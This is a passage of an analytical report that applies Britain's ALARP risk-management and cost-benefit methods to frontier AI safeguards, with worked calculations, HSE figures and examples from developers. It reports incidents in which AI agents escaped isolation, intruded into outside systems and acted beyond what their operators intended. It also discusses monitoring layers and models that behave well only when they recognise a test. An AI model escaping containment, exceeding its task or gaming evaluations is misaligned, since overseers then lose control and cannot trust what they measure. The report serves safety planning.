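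Not training the model is the surest way to remove the hazard, but a developer can also delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raises concerns about an intrusion at Hugging Face by the company's agents and about early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

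By itself, a delay only moves the risk to a later date, so a developer that lists one in the log should record what it will do with the time. The AI Security Institute also paused its most dangerous cyber tests after its incident. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. Where a test doesn't need the internet, removing access is an easy way to remove part of the hazard.

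Substitution means using a less dangerous model for the same job. The developer might train it on data without detailed attack methods, for example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, discusses the weaknesses of this in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A model may work out dangerous methods by combining harmless material, and a user can put the missing knowledge back by including it in a request. The Forum also describes two less proven techniques:

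- Distillation could produce a specialised model that lacks certain dangerous knowledge, but a developer would need several such models to cover different uses.
- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training, but someone may be able to restore it by training the model further on a small dataset.

A simpler kind of substitution is to give risky tasks to a weaker model. In the scenario that Mylius analysed, a less capable and more trusted model can rewrite suspicious code, though the result is less useful.

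Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to place in the order. Like substitution, it changes the model, but it leaves the dangerous ability available to anyone who gets past the refusal.

A developer contains a model by limiting what it can reach. OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Where agents need a network, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. The coding company should therefore be cautious when estimating how much risk containment will remove.

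Restricting access limits who can use the model and what they can do with it. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity checks, tiers of access and staged deployment. In a staged release, the coding company would start with a few verified customers and admit more if nothing went wrong. The company could then learn how customers use the model while there are few possible attackers. Staged release works only if the company can still pause or reverse it, so it would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

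Monitoring comes lower in the order because it can only detect dangerous behaviour that has already begun. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. It's hard to say how much risk this removes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are "poorly understood" and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. If the coding company relies on monitoring, it should plan to retest the monitor with each new model.

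The last resort is to respond once an incident has begun. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. That could end a long intrusion early, but an agent can delete a file or send a password in much less time. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and checking that containment works before restarting agents. The drills and the reporting channel would cost the coding company little, so it would need an unusually good reason to leave them out.

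Developers tend to favour measures near the bottom of this order. The Frontier Model Forum says they rely more on measures after deployment than on methods such as filtering training data and unlearning, because they can implement and assess the later measures more reliably. That can be a legitimate reason under ALARP, since a well-tested filter on requests may remove more risk than an unlearning method that an attacker can quickly reverse. But it is a poor reason to reject delay or the removal of an unnecessary internet connection, because nobody doubts that those measures work while they are in force.

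### Step five: comparison with good practice

Before it calculates any costs, the company checks its list of measures against good practice, which it has to adopt or match. This is difficult because Britain has no regulator for frontier AI and the industry is too young to have its own settled minimum standard.

People have described these practices in much the same terms for three years. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum still called its members' practices "emerging" in 2025. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute said that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute hopes to help establish best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements and has no regulatory powers to do so.

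Some official guidance exists. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes. That document covers evaluating models, which helps a developer estimate a risk but not choose precautions. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are closer to what the coding company needs, because they set out specific precautions and come from bodies that don't sell AI models. However, they are voluntary and American. The agencies wrote them mainly for training and evaluation, but say they may also apply to companies deploying such agents.

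The company could instead look at what its competitors do. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and its December 2025 version gives these counts:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
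| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

These counts can help the company find measures it has forgotten, but they are a poor guide to which measures are good enough. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployed models, but the safeguards are meant to prevent different things. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, emphasise risks in particular fields more than catastrophes. Testing for full capabilities comes last in the table, although a developer that underestimates what its model can do may choose the wrong safeguards.

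The typical company also appears to set a low standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The assessment acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and the scores measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are. Still, a developer at the median could improve a great deal by copying what its competitors already do.

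Ziosi and colleagues add that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management, and may even undermine it. If the whole AI industry omits a step that older industries consider essential, comparing AI companies with each other won't reveal the omission.

Something similar happened with containment. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) among common measures. According to EconoTimes, the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The AI Security Institute described its own incident as one of several across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended during tests. If the coding company had compared its containment with its competitors' in June, it might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

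OpenAI's account of its safeguards in November raises the opposite problem. It describes one of the richest developers after a serious incident, and HSE does not expect every company to match the highest standard that a few have reached. OpenAI's monitoring of all internal tool use is therefore not automatically good practice for everyone, but it shows that such monitoring is possible. A smaller developer that refuses to do the same could no longer say that nobody knows how, and would have to argue from cost or a difference in risk.

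Until a regulator decides what counts as good practice, the safest course is to include a measure if an independent body recommends it for the same hazard and there is some evidence that it works. A measure that is common but does not meet these conditions should go into the cost comparison with the rest. When there is little good practice to follow, the company has to justify more of its decisions not to adopt a measure individually.

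### A sample log

The log below has no entry for response because the coding company can already cut off its agent for every customer within a minute and practises doing so each month. A real log would be much longer and would name the person responsible for each entry. The company provisionally treats only the third measure as good practice, because the American agencies recommend it for a closely related hazard. The other four go forward to the cost comparison.

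| Further measure | Place in the order | What it could prevent | Standing as good practice | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delay release by three months and use the time to test for break-ins and fix what the tests find | Remove, for a time | All harm from release during the delay, and some afterwards if the fixes work | None settled, though OpenAI has paused training for similar reasons | Weigh the cost |
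| 2. Retrain the model without detailed attack methods | Substitute | Attacks by customers who lack expertise, unless they supply the methods themselves | The Frontier Model Forum describes the technique and its limits | Weigh the cost |
| 3. Let the agent connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | Contain | Intrusions into systems that have nothing to do with the customer's task | NIST, NSA and CISA recommend it, mainly for training and testing | Adopt it, or show that an alternative works as well |
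| 4. Release only to 200 verified businesses for the first six months | Restrict access | Misuse by anonymous customers, and widespread harm from a flaw that nobody has found | Common, but not an agreed minimum | Weigh the cost |
| 5. Check every command and block dangerous ones before they run | Monitor | Both deliberate attacks and cases where the agent oversteps its task | OpenAI uses blocking safeguards, but there is no agreed standard | Weigh the cost |

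## Weighing a measure's cost against the risk it removes

Once a developer has its list of further measures, it can apply the test of gross disproportion to each one. With the risk removed split into a probability and a number of deaths, it may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *F* × Δ*p* × *N* × *V*,

where

- *C* is what the measure would cost each year,
- *F* is the disproportion factor,
- Δ*p* is the cut in the yearly probability of the harmful event,
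- *N* is the number of people the event would kill, and
- *V* is the money value of preventing one death.

Δ*p* times *N* is the number of deaths the measure would prevent in an average year. The whole right-hand side is the spending ceiling, the most the developer could be required to spend on the measure in a year.

For the coding company, eliminating the 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a hospital failure that kills 1,000 people would prevent 0.1 deaths a year. If *V* is £2 million and *F* is 10, the ceiling is £2 million a year. Suppose retraining the agent without detailed attack methods would cost £20 million, and the company expects to sell the agent for two years. HSE lets duty holders spread a one-off cost over the period it covers, so retraining would cost £10 million a year. That is five times the ceiling even if retraining removed all the risk, so on these figures the company could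 refuse to do it. A real calculation would also include every other death and injury that retraining might prevent.

### HSE's figures for *F* and *V*

The courts have given no authoritative guidance on *F*, but HSE's inspectors have rules of thumb. Nuclear inspectors started from the figures HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar figures.

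A duty holder has to justify the factor it chooses, and HSE suggests looking at the factor that others have applied to comparable hazards. HSE gives two reasons for using a higher factor when the risk is greater. Society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. Estimates are also imprecise, and a mistake leads to more deaths when the risk is high. An AI catastrophe could kill many people at once and its probability is hard to estimate, so a frontier developer would struggle to justify a factor near the bottom of the range.

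HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives *V* as £1,336,800 per death, or twice that for a death from cancer. These are 2003 prices, and industries update them. UKOPA, the British pipeline operators' association, revised its own figure in the January 2026 edition of *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The examples here use a round £2 million.

Some engineers reject the official value. Thomas (2019) argues that the method behind it has "lost credibility" and prefers the J-value, which uses actuarial and economic data to calculate the most it is reasonable to spend on extending people's lives. A developer who doubted the official value could run the calculation with a higher and a lower value to see whether the decision changed.

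HSE's checklist includes a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the explosion would be worth £9,283 over the life of the plant:

| Harm | People affected | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
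| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the owner might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000, or about £3,700 a year, to remove the risk completely. An owner who wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it. The sum is small for a disaster with 360 casualties because the disaster is so improbable.

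HSE treats this as a coarse screen for sorting measures, and a cost-benefit analysis can't be the whole of an ALARP demonstration.

### One threshold, two answers

A hypothetical developer has a policy of keeping the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 a year. The catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. A further measure would cost £30 million a year and halve the probability of the catastrophe. As before, *V* is £2 million and *F* is 10.

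| Risk before the measure | Deaths if it happens | Deaths prevented per year | Spending ceiling per year | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | £10 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | £50 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | £1 billion | No |

The risk is below the developer's threshold in every row, so a threshold argument would always succeed. With 10,000 deaths, the answer changes at a starting risk of about 1 in 3,300. If the developer publishes only that its risk is below 1 in 1,000, readers can't tell whether it is above or below 1 in 3,300. They also need to know how many people the catastrophe would kill.

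The choice of *F* also matters. At 1 in 2,000, a factor of 3 would lower the ceiling to £15 million, and the developer could refuse the measure. But it would have to explain why it had used HSE's figure for workers when the people at risk were the public.

Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the refusal may not be justified. HSE warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost exceeds the ceiling by a smaller factor, HSE does not find the refusal compelling unless the duty holder has already used the most cautious values. Here the cost is exactly three times the ceiling. If the true risk were 1 in 3,000, the ceiling would be £33 million and the developer should have taken the measure. HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion changes when one or more assumptions are changed. A developer who cannot estimate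 the probability even roughly needs another way to decide.

The developer's threshold of 1 in 2,000 is also loose by British standards, since it exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a major industrial site. If a regulator applied that limit here, the developer could not use cost as an excuse for leaving the risk in place. Within the limit, the level of risk can still determine whether a cheaper measure is required. The developer could refuse a £15 million measure at a risk of 1 in 10,000 but would have to take it at 1 in 6,000, where the ceiling on required spending is about £17 million.

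### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

Developers seldom publish what a safeguard costs. The best-known figure is the 20% overhead of OpenAI's additional monitoring. eWeek took the overhead to apply to the computing power needed during development. Constantin (2026) called it "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI put the overhead of its safety monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and said that the overhead varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* correctly describes the increase as about 20% of the compute cost of what the system covers. The figure applies only to monitored inference, so if that made up a quarter of a company's computing, a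 20% overhead would add 5% to the total.

As of August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For the stronger Astra model, it covered all inference with tools. OpenAI gave neither the system's financial cost nor an estimate of the risk it removed, so outsiders can't apply the formula to it.

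A smaller company could do the calculation itself. Suppose the coding company spends £5 million a year running its agent, and checking every command before it runs would add 20%, or £1 million. The ceiling for removing the whole risk of the hospital failure was £2 million a year, so the company would have to adopt the checks if they removed at least half of that risk. A much larger company with the same percentage overhead and the same risk might be able to refuse. If its agent cost £500 million a year to run, the checks would cost £100 million. But more people would use that agent, so it would probably also pose more risk.

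### Keeping expensive safeguards for the riskiest work

The usual objection to costly safeguards, that a competitor who leaves them out can sell a cheaper product, is most persuasive when the safeguard applies to everything the model does. A check that costs 100 times as much as the action it examines adds only 10% to the total cost if the developer uses it on one action in a thousand. A developer can also arrange the work so that dangerous actions pass through a few points, just as a company lets only a handful of employees make payments from its bank account.

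Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects duty holders to consider whether a measure that would cost too much across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable in places where the risk is particularly high or the cost is low.

This could reverse the refusal in the hypothetical case. At a starting risk of 1 in 10,000, the measure's £30 million cost was three times its ceiling. If a tenth of the model's work accounts for nine-tenths of the benefit, covering only that tenth would cost £3 million against a ceiling of £9 million, so the developer would have to do it. Covering the rest would cost £27 million against a ceiling of £1 million, and the developer could refuse. Anyone reviewing a refusal should therefore ask whether the developer costed a partial version.

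It is hard to know in advance which work is dangerous. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, these did not include the work of the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

A safer design runs a light check on everything and a more accurate check, which needs more computing power, only on what the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens conversations this way with two classifiers. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first classifier can flag more exchanges without annoying many innocent users. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this design made the system about as robust as an earlier one that checked every exchange, with 5.4 times less computing overhead.

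OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar monitoring system. Its first layer consists of probes that inspect the model's internal activity. Next come a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and then people respond. The 20% overhead therefore already reflects saving the most resource-intensive checks for suspicious cases.

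Savings like these can also make an earlier decision to reject a measure out of date. If the coding company had rejected a £5 million filter because it exceeded the company's £2 million ceiling, a 5.4-fold fall in cost would bring the price down to about £930,000, and the company would have to reconsider. But it would need to test the whole system, because the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses.

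### Anthropic's training delay

Delay is another measure that a company has actually taken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company he runs, including postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

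*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because Amodei is describing what the company gives up and Lifland is describing how much extra time the world gets. The formula's Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe from the extra security and alignment work, and neither figure measures it. Two or three days would be a small gain relative to six weeks if delay were the only aim, but Anthropic's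 main aim was to improve its safeguards.

The coding company's proposed three-month delay shows the difference. Waiting would avoid a quarter of one year's risk, or 0.025 expected deaths, which gives a ceiling of £500,000. If the company also used the time to find and fix weaknesses, and this halved the risk over the next two years, it would prevent another 0.1 expected deaths and add £2 million to the ceiling. Four-fifths of the value would come from the fixes, so the company should also ask whether it could make them without waiting.

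Lifland's group expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The group estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. That estimate assumes repeated waits, so it is not exactly comparable to the estimate for a single training delay. Still, a developer that wants to slow dangerous capabilities should compare several kinds of delay before choosing one or rejecting them all.

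The cost of a delay depends on whether the developer loses income or merely receives it later. HSE gives the example of an oil platform that stops work for a safety improvement. The oil is still in the ground, so the owner can't count it as lost production, but can count the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. A frontier model is different because newer models soon replace it. If its successor will replace it on a fixed date, a six-week delay means six weeks of lost sales. If the developer delays its whole series of models by six weeks, much of the income is only postponed, though the developer loses income from customers who go to a rival in the meantime.

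HSE also expects duty holders to fit safety work into planned downtime where they can. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that the pause was a hollow gesture, and wondered whether Anthropic would simply spend the time on later stages of training as part of its normal cycle. Under ALARP, a delay that fitted the normal cycle would cost less, so a developer would find it harder to refuse.

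### Which costs count

A developer's ability to pay does not affect whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable. HSE says it has to treat duty holders equally, so it ignores their size, their finances and whether a project would remain viable. A start-up can't refuse a £1 million safeguard because it has only £500,000 in the bank, and a rich company doesn't have to buy a grossly disproportionate safeguard just because it can afford to.

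**Lost revenue** counts in part. A duty holder can include losses from a shutdown needed to install a measure, and continuing losses if the measure slows production, but it has to subtract anything the measure saves. Suppose the coding company sells only to 200 verified businesses for six months and turns away customers who would have paid £2 million. If serving them would have cost £1.5 million, the company has given up £500,000. It would also have to subtract any savings on support staff or on repairing damage from attacks.

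A duty holder can count a cost only if the safety measure requires it and the duty holder bears it itself. According to The Next Web, OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for its monitoring. If it did, it couldn't count the money it recovered from them as a cost.

**Lost public benefit** does not count as a cost, because HSE's checklist excludes costs that fall on anyone other than the duty holder. Yet avoiding that loss is one of the most common reasons for building AI quickly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that failing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits. Public benefit matters more when a government decides how much risk to tolerate from an activity.

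A developer might argue that losing a model's benefits is itself a risk. HSE says a duty holder should not introduce a measure if the dangers it creates, once properly controlled, are greater than those it prevents. If a hospital relied on a model to spot sepsis, switching the model off could kill patients, and the developer would have a good argument for keeping it on. The argument is much weaker for cures that a future model might discover. HSE's examples are measures that expose people to a new danger, such as scaffolding that protects pedestrians but puts the workers who build it at risk of falling. Missing out on a possible cure is not obviously a danger of that kind.

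A developer could also argue that a measure would defeat the purpose of its business. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depended on that design, but it expects such cases to be rare. A company whose purpose is to build frontier models might use this argument against a requirement to stop training them. It could not use the argument to refuse monitoring, a staged release or a six-week delay.

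### Ground lost to rivals

Competition is the hardest cost to classify because developers use it to make two different arguments.

The commercial argument against a safety measure is that customers will leave for a competitor whose model is faster, cheaper or less restricted. HSE's guidance doesn't directly cover this. On the most natural reading, a developer can count profit lost as a direct result of the measure if it has evidence, such as sales figures from a trial. It can't count a general fear of falling behind, or the possibility that the company will fail, since HSE excludes viability. If the law made every developer take the same measure, much of this loss would disappear, because customers could avoid the measure only by switching to a developer outside the law's reach.

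The safety argument against slowing down is that someone more dangerous would get ahead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a claim about the measure's effect on risk, so it belongs in Δ*p*, not *C*. HSE has a rule for a similar situation. If a factory installs a fan that blows harmful fumes away from workers and towards neighbours, it has to subtract the neighbours' added risk from the workers' benefit.

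The hypothetical developer could use the same rule. At a starting risk of 1 in 2,000, its measure cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000, so it has to pay the £30 million. If it wanted to refuse because some customers would move to a careless rival, it would have to show that the move would raise the rival's yearly probability of causing the same catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000, which is 40% of the reduction the measure achieves. Even that might not be enough, because HSE confines the assessment to risks that the duty holder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate, and the rival makes its own decisions.

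The argument is strongest against long delays and weakest against safeguards that rivals and customers would hardly notice, such as monitoring a company's own research agents. A careful developer can also make its rivals more careful. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies take more interest in that practice. If so, a safeguard may reduce risk at other companies too, and the developer should count that as part of the safeguard's benefit.

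Counting competitive position as a cost would also mean that developers had to adopt fewer safeguards as the race got closer, because each safeguard would cost more. Yet Amodei himself says that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks of AI worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate but both would be better off if they cooperated. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic responds that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. A developer that refuses a delay because of its rivals could therefore list a joint delay as a separate measure and record whether it had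 asked them to join one.

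## Deciding when probabilities are unknown or harm could be catastrophic

The coding company could weigh costs against risk because it had estimated the probability of a hospital failure and the number of people it would kill. Nobody has a well-founded probability for the worst harms that frontier developers worry about, and those harms might kill everyone.

### When the harm looks infinite

If the harm, *N* × *V*, is infinite, the cost formula sets no spending limit on any measure that reduces the probability at all. A developer would have to buy a £1 billion safeguard that cuts the yearly probability by one in a trillion, and would also have to abandon the model. Feakins and colleagues suggested that ALARP eases the problem of a seemingly infinite harm, because a developer may stop reducing the risk once doing more would be grossly disproportionate, but under this formula no finite cost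 is disproportionate to reducing the probability of an infinite harm.

If a catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, the developer can't rank its options, because halving the probability of catastrophe and cutting it by one in a trillion both have infinite value. If a measure eliminates one route to catastrophe but makes another slightly more likely, its net value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

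One option is to cap the harm at the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, which at £2 million a death is a loss of £16 quadrillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £160 million a year to cut the yearly probability by 1 in a billion. But a £30 million measure would be compulsory if it cut the probability by 1 in 5 billion and not if it cut it by 1 in 50 billion, and no test could distinguish between those reductions. The choice of cap is also a moral one. Counting only the 70 million people in Britain would lower it more than a hundredfold, while counting future generations would raise it with no obvious limit.

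HSE's own answer is to set a limit on risk. It says society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", and an activity that poses such a risk fails before anyone compares costs. So a developer who really believed the harm was infinite would have a reason not to deploy the model, which is the opposite of what Feakins and colleagues suggested. But a literal ban on any chance of extreme harm would also close laboratories that study dangerous viruses, so a workable limit has to allow some probability above zero.

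The developer could also choose safeguards based on which outcomes are possible, without weighting them by probability. The precautionary principle is the best-known rule of this kind, but decision theorists disagree about whether it is coherent. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* defends it against Peterson's objection, partly by arguing that some kinds of loss may not be comparable with others.

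### Accidents that kill many people

HSE's published limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year, is a single figure. HSE's guidance for major-accident sites, since withdrawn, extended it by assuming that the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the limit for an accident killing *N* or more people is 0.01/*N* a year:

| Deaths | Limit per year |
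|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

As the number of deaths grows without bound, the limit falls towards zero, so an infinite harm would again mean a ban. The coding company's 1 in 10,000 risk of killing 1,000 people was within HSE's single figure but is ten times the table's extended limit. A developer who relied on the single figure would need a good reason for ignoring the extension.

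The same guidance shows a limit to British practice as a model for AI. HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in "purely societally based" risks, which mattered because many people might die at once rather than because any one person was in much danger. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily. Many catastrophic AI risks, including the coding company's, would fit that description, since they are spread over whole populations. An enforcement policy doesn't change the law, but even a chemical company with a similar risk might not have faced enforcement.

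HSE favours a higher disproportion factor when one accident could kill many people, but how much higher is less clear. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance, research had questioned formulas that count one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each, and inspectors were to rely on expected deaths instead. A developer assessing a catastrophic risk therefore has little support for using a factor of 1,000, because *N* already counts every death.

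### What HSE does without a probability

HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Under uncertainty, people know which factors matter but can't say how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. Under ignorance, they have missed a factor altogether, as Anthropic did when it overlooked its contractor platforms. Better statistics can't fix that, so HSE involves people from many disciplines and exposes its reasoning to outsiders early.

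If nobody can estimate how likely an event is, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If the consequences are unclear, HSE assumes those too. For example, it might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and then require very strict controls. The assumed scenarios have to be credible, but as uncertainty grows they move from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible.

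HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur and too little information to assess the risk in the usual way. A good reason can be a similarity to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about. A developer therefore couldn't dismiss loss of control over an AI system merely because it had never led to a catastrophe. But the British government's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) warns that someone who misunderstood the criteria could use them to support almost any intervention where there is little evidence of a problem.

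For example, under the cost formula, if the coding company assumed that the hospital failure was certain, its spending ceiling would rise from £2 million a year to £20 billion, and almost every measure would be compulsory. Assuming the worst helps the company decide which safeguards must exist, such as a way to cut off the agent, but not how much to spend on them.

Two of HSE's other rules apply directly to testing AI models. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence. It also notes that inspecting a component more often makes engineers surer about whether it will fail, but doesn't make failure less likely unless someone acts on the results. Similarly, more testing of a model reduces risk only if the developer is prepared to change something in response.

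### No accident record, and an attacker who adapts

An accident record can't establish how likely a very rare catastrophe is. To show with 95% confidence that a model's risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. Running a thousand copies for a year would not help much, because they would share the same flaws.

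For a new hazard, HSE looks for a similar one that people already understand. This could work fairly well for AI-assisted hacking, because human hackers have left a long record of how they break into hospitals and what happens next. It works less well for a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model is partly comparable to a dishonest employee but, unlike an employee, it can run as thousands of copies.

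The disproportion factor, which is partly an allowance for imprecise estimates, also helps little when an estimate could be wrong by a very large factor. HSE notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. A factor of 10 can compensate for a risk estimate that is three times too low but not for one that is a thousand times too low, and for some AI risks nobody could rule out an error that large.

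Unlike a corroding pipe, someone who wants to misuse a model will look for ways around its safeguards, keep trying until something works, and perhaps tell others. Suppose a new filter stops 90% of attacks in its first month but only 20% by its sixth, after a workaround has spread. A developer who used the first figure would greatly overestimate the filter's benefit and might reject a better measure because the filter seemed to have removed most of the risk.

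HSE's approach can accommodate this, because HSE expects duty holders to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which includes attackers looking for workarounds. The credible worst case is an attacker who knows the safeguards and has plenty of time. Red-teamers can play that part, so a developer can learn how well a safeguard holds up against a determined attack without knowing how often such attacks will come. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is harder to deal with, because the developer may never see the behaviour that needs measuring.

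### Objections to ALARP itself

Risk researchers had criticised ALARP long before anyone applied it to AI. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, tried to resolve an apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) also examined the relationship in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*. If ALARP can require a company to spend £10 million on a benefit worth £1 million, the other £9 million looks wasted. Critics have pointed out that this money could save far more lives elsewhere, such as among children in poor countries.

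But a company that refuses a safeguard usually keeps the savings rather than giving them to children in poor countries, and it leaves the risk with people who may never have agreed to it. The extra spending also partly protects against underestimating the safeguard's benefit. If the true benefit could be ten times the estimate, a factor of 10 gives the same answer as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that cautiously uses the higher figure. A developer who has already used very cautious figures therefore has a fair argument for a lower factor, although HSE insists that the disproportion must always be gross.

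Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* calls it a myth that cost-benefit analysis can verify ALARP. This is a good objection to demonstrations that consist only of a calculation, but HSE doesn't accept those either. Aven also calls it a myth that risk acceptance criteria help to achieve a high standard of safety. Threshold arguments depend on such criteria, so a developer can't cite Aven against ALARP and then rely on a threshold instead.

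*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a limit on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. ALARP creates a similar incentive, since a developer who wants to refuse a safety measure benefits from underestimating how much it would reduce risk. That underestimate may be easier to catch, because outsiders can sometimes test a single safeguard but can't test a claim about the total chance of catastrophe.

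Precautions can also backfire. *Contributions to risk management*, a University of Stavanger thesis, argues that side effects may offset the intended benefit of a safety measure, and that decision-makers can give caution too much weight. For example, a filter that stops an AI model from finding security flaws would also stop a hospital from using the model to find flaws in its own systems. HSE's rules on transferred risk partly address this objection by requiring duty holders to count some of these side effects, but a developer has to notice them first.

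The nuclear industry provides the best evidence that ALARP can be taken too far in practice. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a British regulatory review as finding that companies and regulators had focused increasingly on "as low as" and less on "reasonably practicable". *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that uncertainty can make projects longer and more expensive. Properly applied, the test lets a duty holder stop adding safeguards, but AI involves even more uncertainty than nuclear power, so a nervous regulator could always find a reason to ask for another.

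### Deciding without numbers

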